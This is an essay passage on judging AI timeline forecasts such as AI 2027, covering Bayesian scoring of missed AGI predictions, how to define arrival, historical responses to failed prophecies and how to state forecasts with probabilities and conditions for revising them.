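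*AI 2027* erred in both directions. In April 2026 the writers thought events were moving about 65% as fast as in the story, and in August they put the pace at 70–90%. The section on early 2026, which covers the automation of coding, had held up well. But the story also predicted that China would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened, and a survey the writers had chosen to track public attention to AI showed no rise.

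Forecasts that are too slow probably get less attention because they don't embarrass anyone by predicting a disaster that fails to happen. But they can do at least as much damage, since preparing too late is usually worse than preparing too early.

Even so, someone who shares Erdil's doubts about benchmarks could accept all these misses without expecting transformative AI any sooner.

### How much a miss should count

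Suppose one forecaster gives a 25% chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2027, another gives 5%, and AGI doesn't arrive by then. The first forecaster gave this outcome a 75% chance and the second gave it 95%. Under Bayes' rule, a reader should multiply the odds that the first forecaster has the better model of AI by 0.75 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.79. If the reader had thought the two equally likely to have the better model, the first should now get a 44% chance. If the first forecaster had said 90% instead of 25%, the multiplier would be about 0.11.

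| First forecaster's probability of AGI by the end of 2027 | Chance that the first has the better model if AGI doesn't arrive | Chance if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 44% | 83% |
| 50% | 34% | 91% |
| 90% | 10% | 95% |

People who say "they predicted 2027 and they were wrong" about someone in the top row are treating a 25% forecast as if it were a 90% one. But a forecaster who gives low probabilities still loses credibility as misses accumulate. If one forecaster says 25% every January for the coming year, another says 5%, and AGI fails to arrive ten years in a row, the odds favoring the first over the second shrink to 0.79¹⁰ of their starting value, or about 0.09, which is slightly worse than after a single confident miss.

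Lifland and colleagues' probabilities for AI that dominates top experts before January 1, 2028 range from 35% to 65%. If no such AI exists by then, readers should lower the odds that a forecaster in the group is right, relative to a skeptic who gave it 5%. They should multiply those odds by 0.68 for the least confident forecaster and by 0.37 for the most confident. The miss would be significant evidence against the most confident forecaster, unless a deliberate slowdown had caused the delay.

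This arithmetic works only if everyone agrees on what counts as arrival. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but a writer at Redwood Research had to define the term precisely enough to test the prediction. Using that definition, the writer gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. The writer gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but wished it had also predicted what would happen before then.

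### When the date passes

Many people expect believers to become more convinced when a prophecy fails. The idea comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They studied the followers of Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago and said beings from space had warned her of a great flood on December 21, 1954. Her followers expected a flying saucer to rescue them. According to the book, when neither the saucer nor the flood came, believers who had waited together grew more committed and began to seek publicity and converts. Festinger thought that winning converts eased the discomfort of having been wrong, which he called cognitive dissonance.

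In 2025 Thomas Kelly disputed nearly all of this in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, which draws on newly unsealed papers from the study. Kelly found that the group had been seeking converts well before December 21. Afterwards Martin recanted the prophecy, the group broke up and recruiting stopped. The researchers had also interfered with the group by joining it under false pretenses and fabricating psychic messages, and Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority. Kelly argues that the researchers knew the book's central claims were false.

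This makes the book poor evidence about how believers behave when nobody is manipulating them, but it doesn't refute the theory of cognitive dissonance, which also rests on laboratory experiments. It also doesn't show that believers always give up. Martin went on reporting messages from space for decades under another name, so she seems to have abandoned one prediction but kept the beliefs behind it.

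Other groups have responded differently to failed predictions. Around 1960, more than a hundred members of a Pentecostal church spent 42 days in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear attack. They kept their faith, but the psychologists Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden found that they made little effort to convert anyone afterward. Followers of the preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on October 22, 1844. When he did not, many left the movement. Some who stayed concluded that the date was right but the event had taken place in heaven, and their group became the Seventh-day Adventist Church.

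A forecaster could do something similar with AI by deciding in 2028 that AGI had already arrived under a looser definition, and a skeptic could refuse to recognize AGI by tightening the definition each time a machine met it. So far, Kokotajlo has behaved unlike the believers in Festinger's book. When progress seemed slower than he had expected, he moved the date later and was glad to. But the year in the title has not yet passed, and some people who were less involved in making the forecast have given up more for it.

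### Stating a forecast well

A forecaster who took this evidence seriously might write something like this (the numbers are invented): "I give a 20% chance that an AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all mental work by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2032 and 80% by 2045. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doesn't double during 2027, I will move my median at least three years later. If it doubles four times, I will move my median at least two years earlier."

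The three probabilities make it harder for a journalist to treat one year as the whole forecast, and the experiments on trust suggest that stating them in numbers will do little to reduce trust in the forecaster. Defining the event in the same sentence makes the definition harder to change later. A good forecaster would also republish the old probabilities beside each new set, so that readers could compare the old median with the new one.

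The promise to change the dates has less direct support, since none of these experiments tested whether such promises make people trust a forecaster more. They are still worth making because a test set in advance is harder to explain away. The promise should cover surprises in both directions and concern something people can measure within about a year.

Kokotajlo writes down a concrete course of events, then later checks whether reality is following it and how fast. The details in *AI 2027* make the scenario improbable as a whole, but they also make it possible to notice when it goes wrong. A scenario should therefore include the writers' probabilities for its main events, placed where readers will see them before they reach the catastrophe.

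If the forecaster wants people to act, the road-salting results suggest adding a recommendation that makes sense at the stated probability. "There is a 20% chance, and that is enough to justify outside safety tests now" is more useful than the probability or the recommendation alone. It also remains defensible if AI has not arrived by the end of 2028, because the case for the tests did not depend on it arriving that year.
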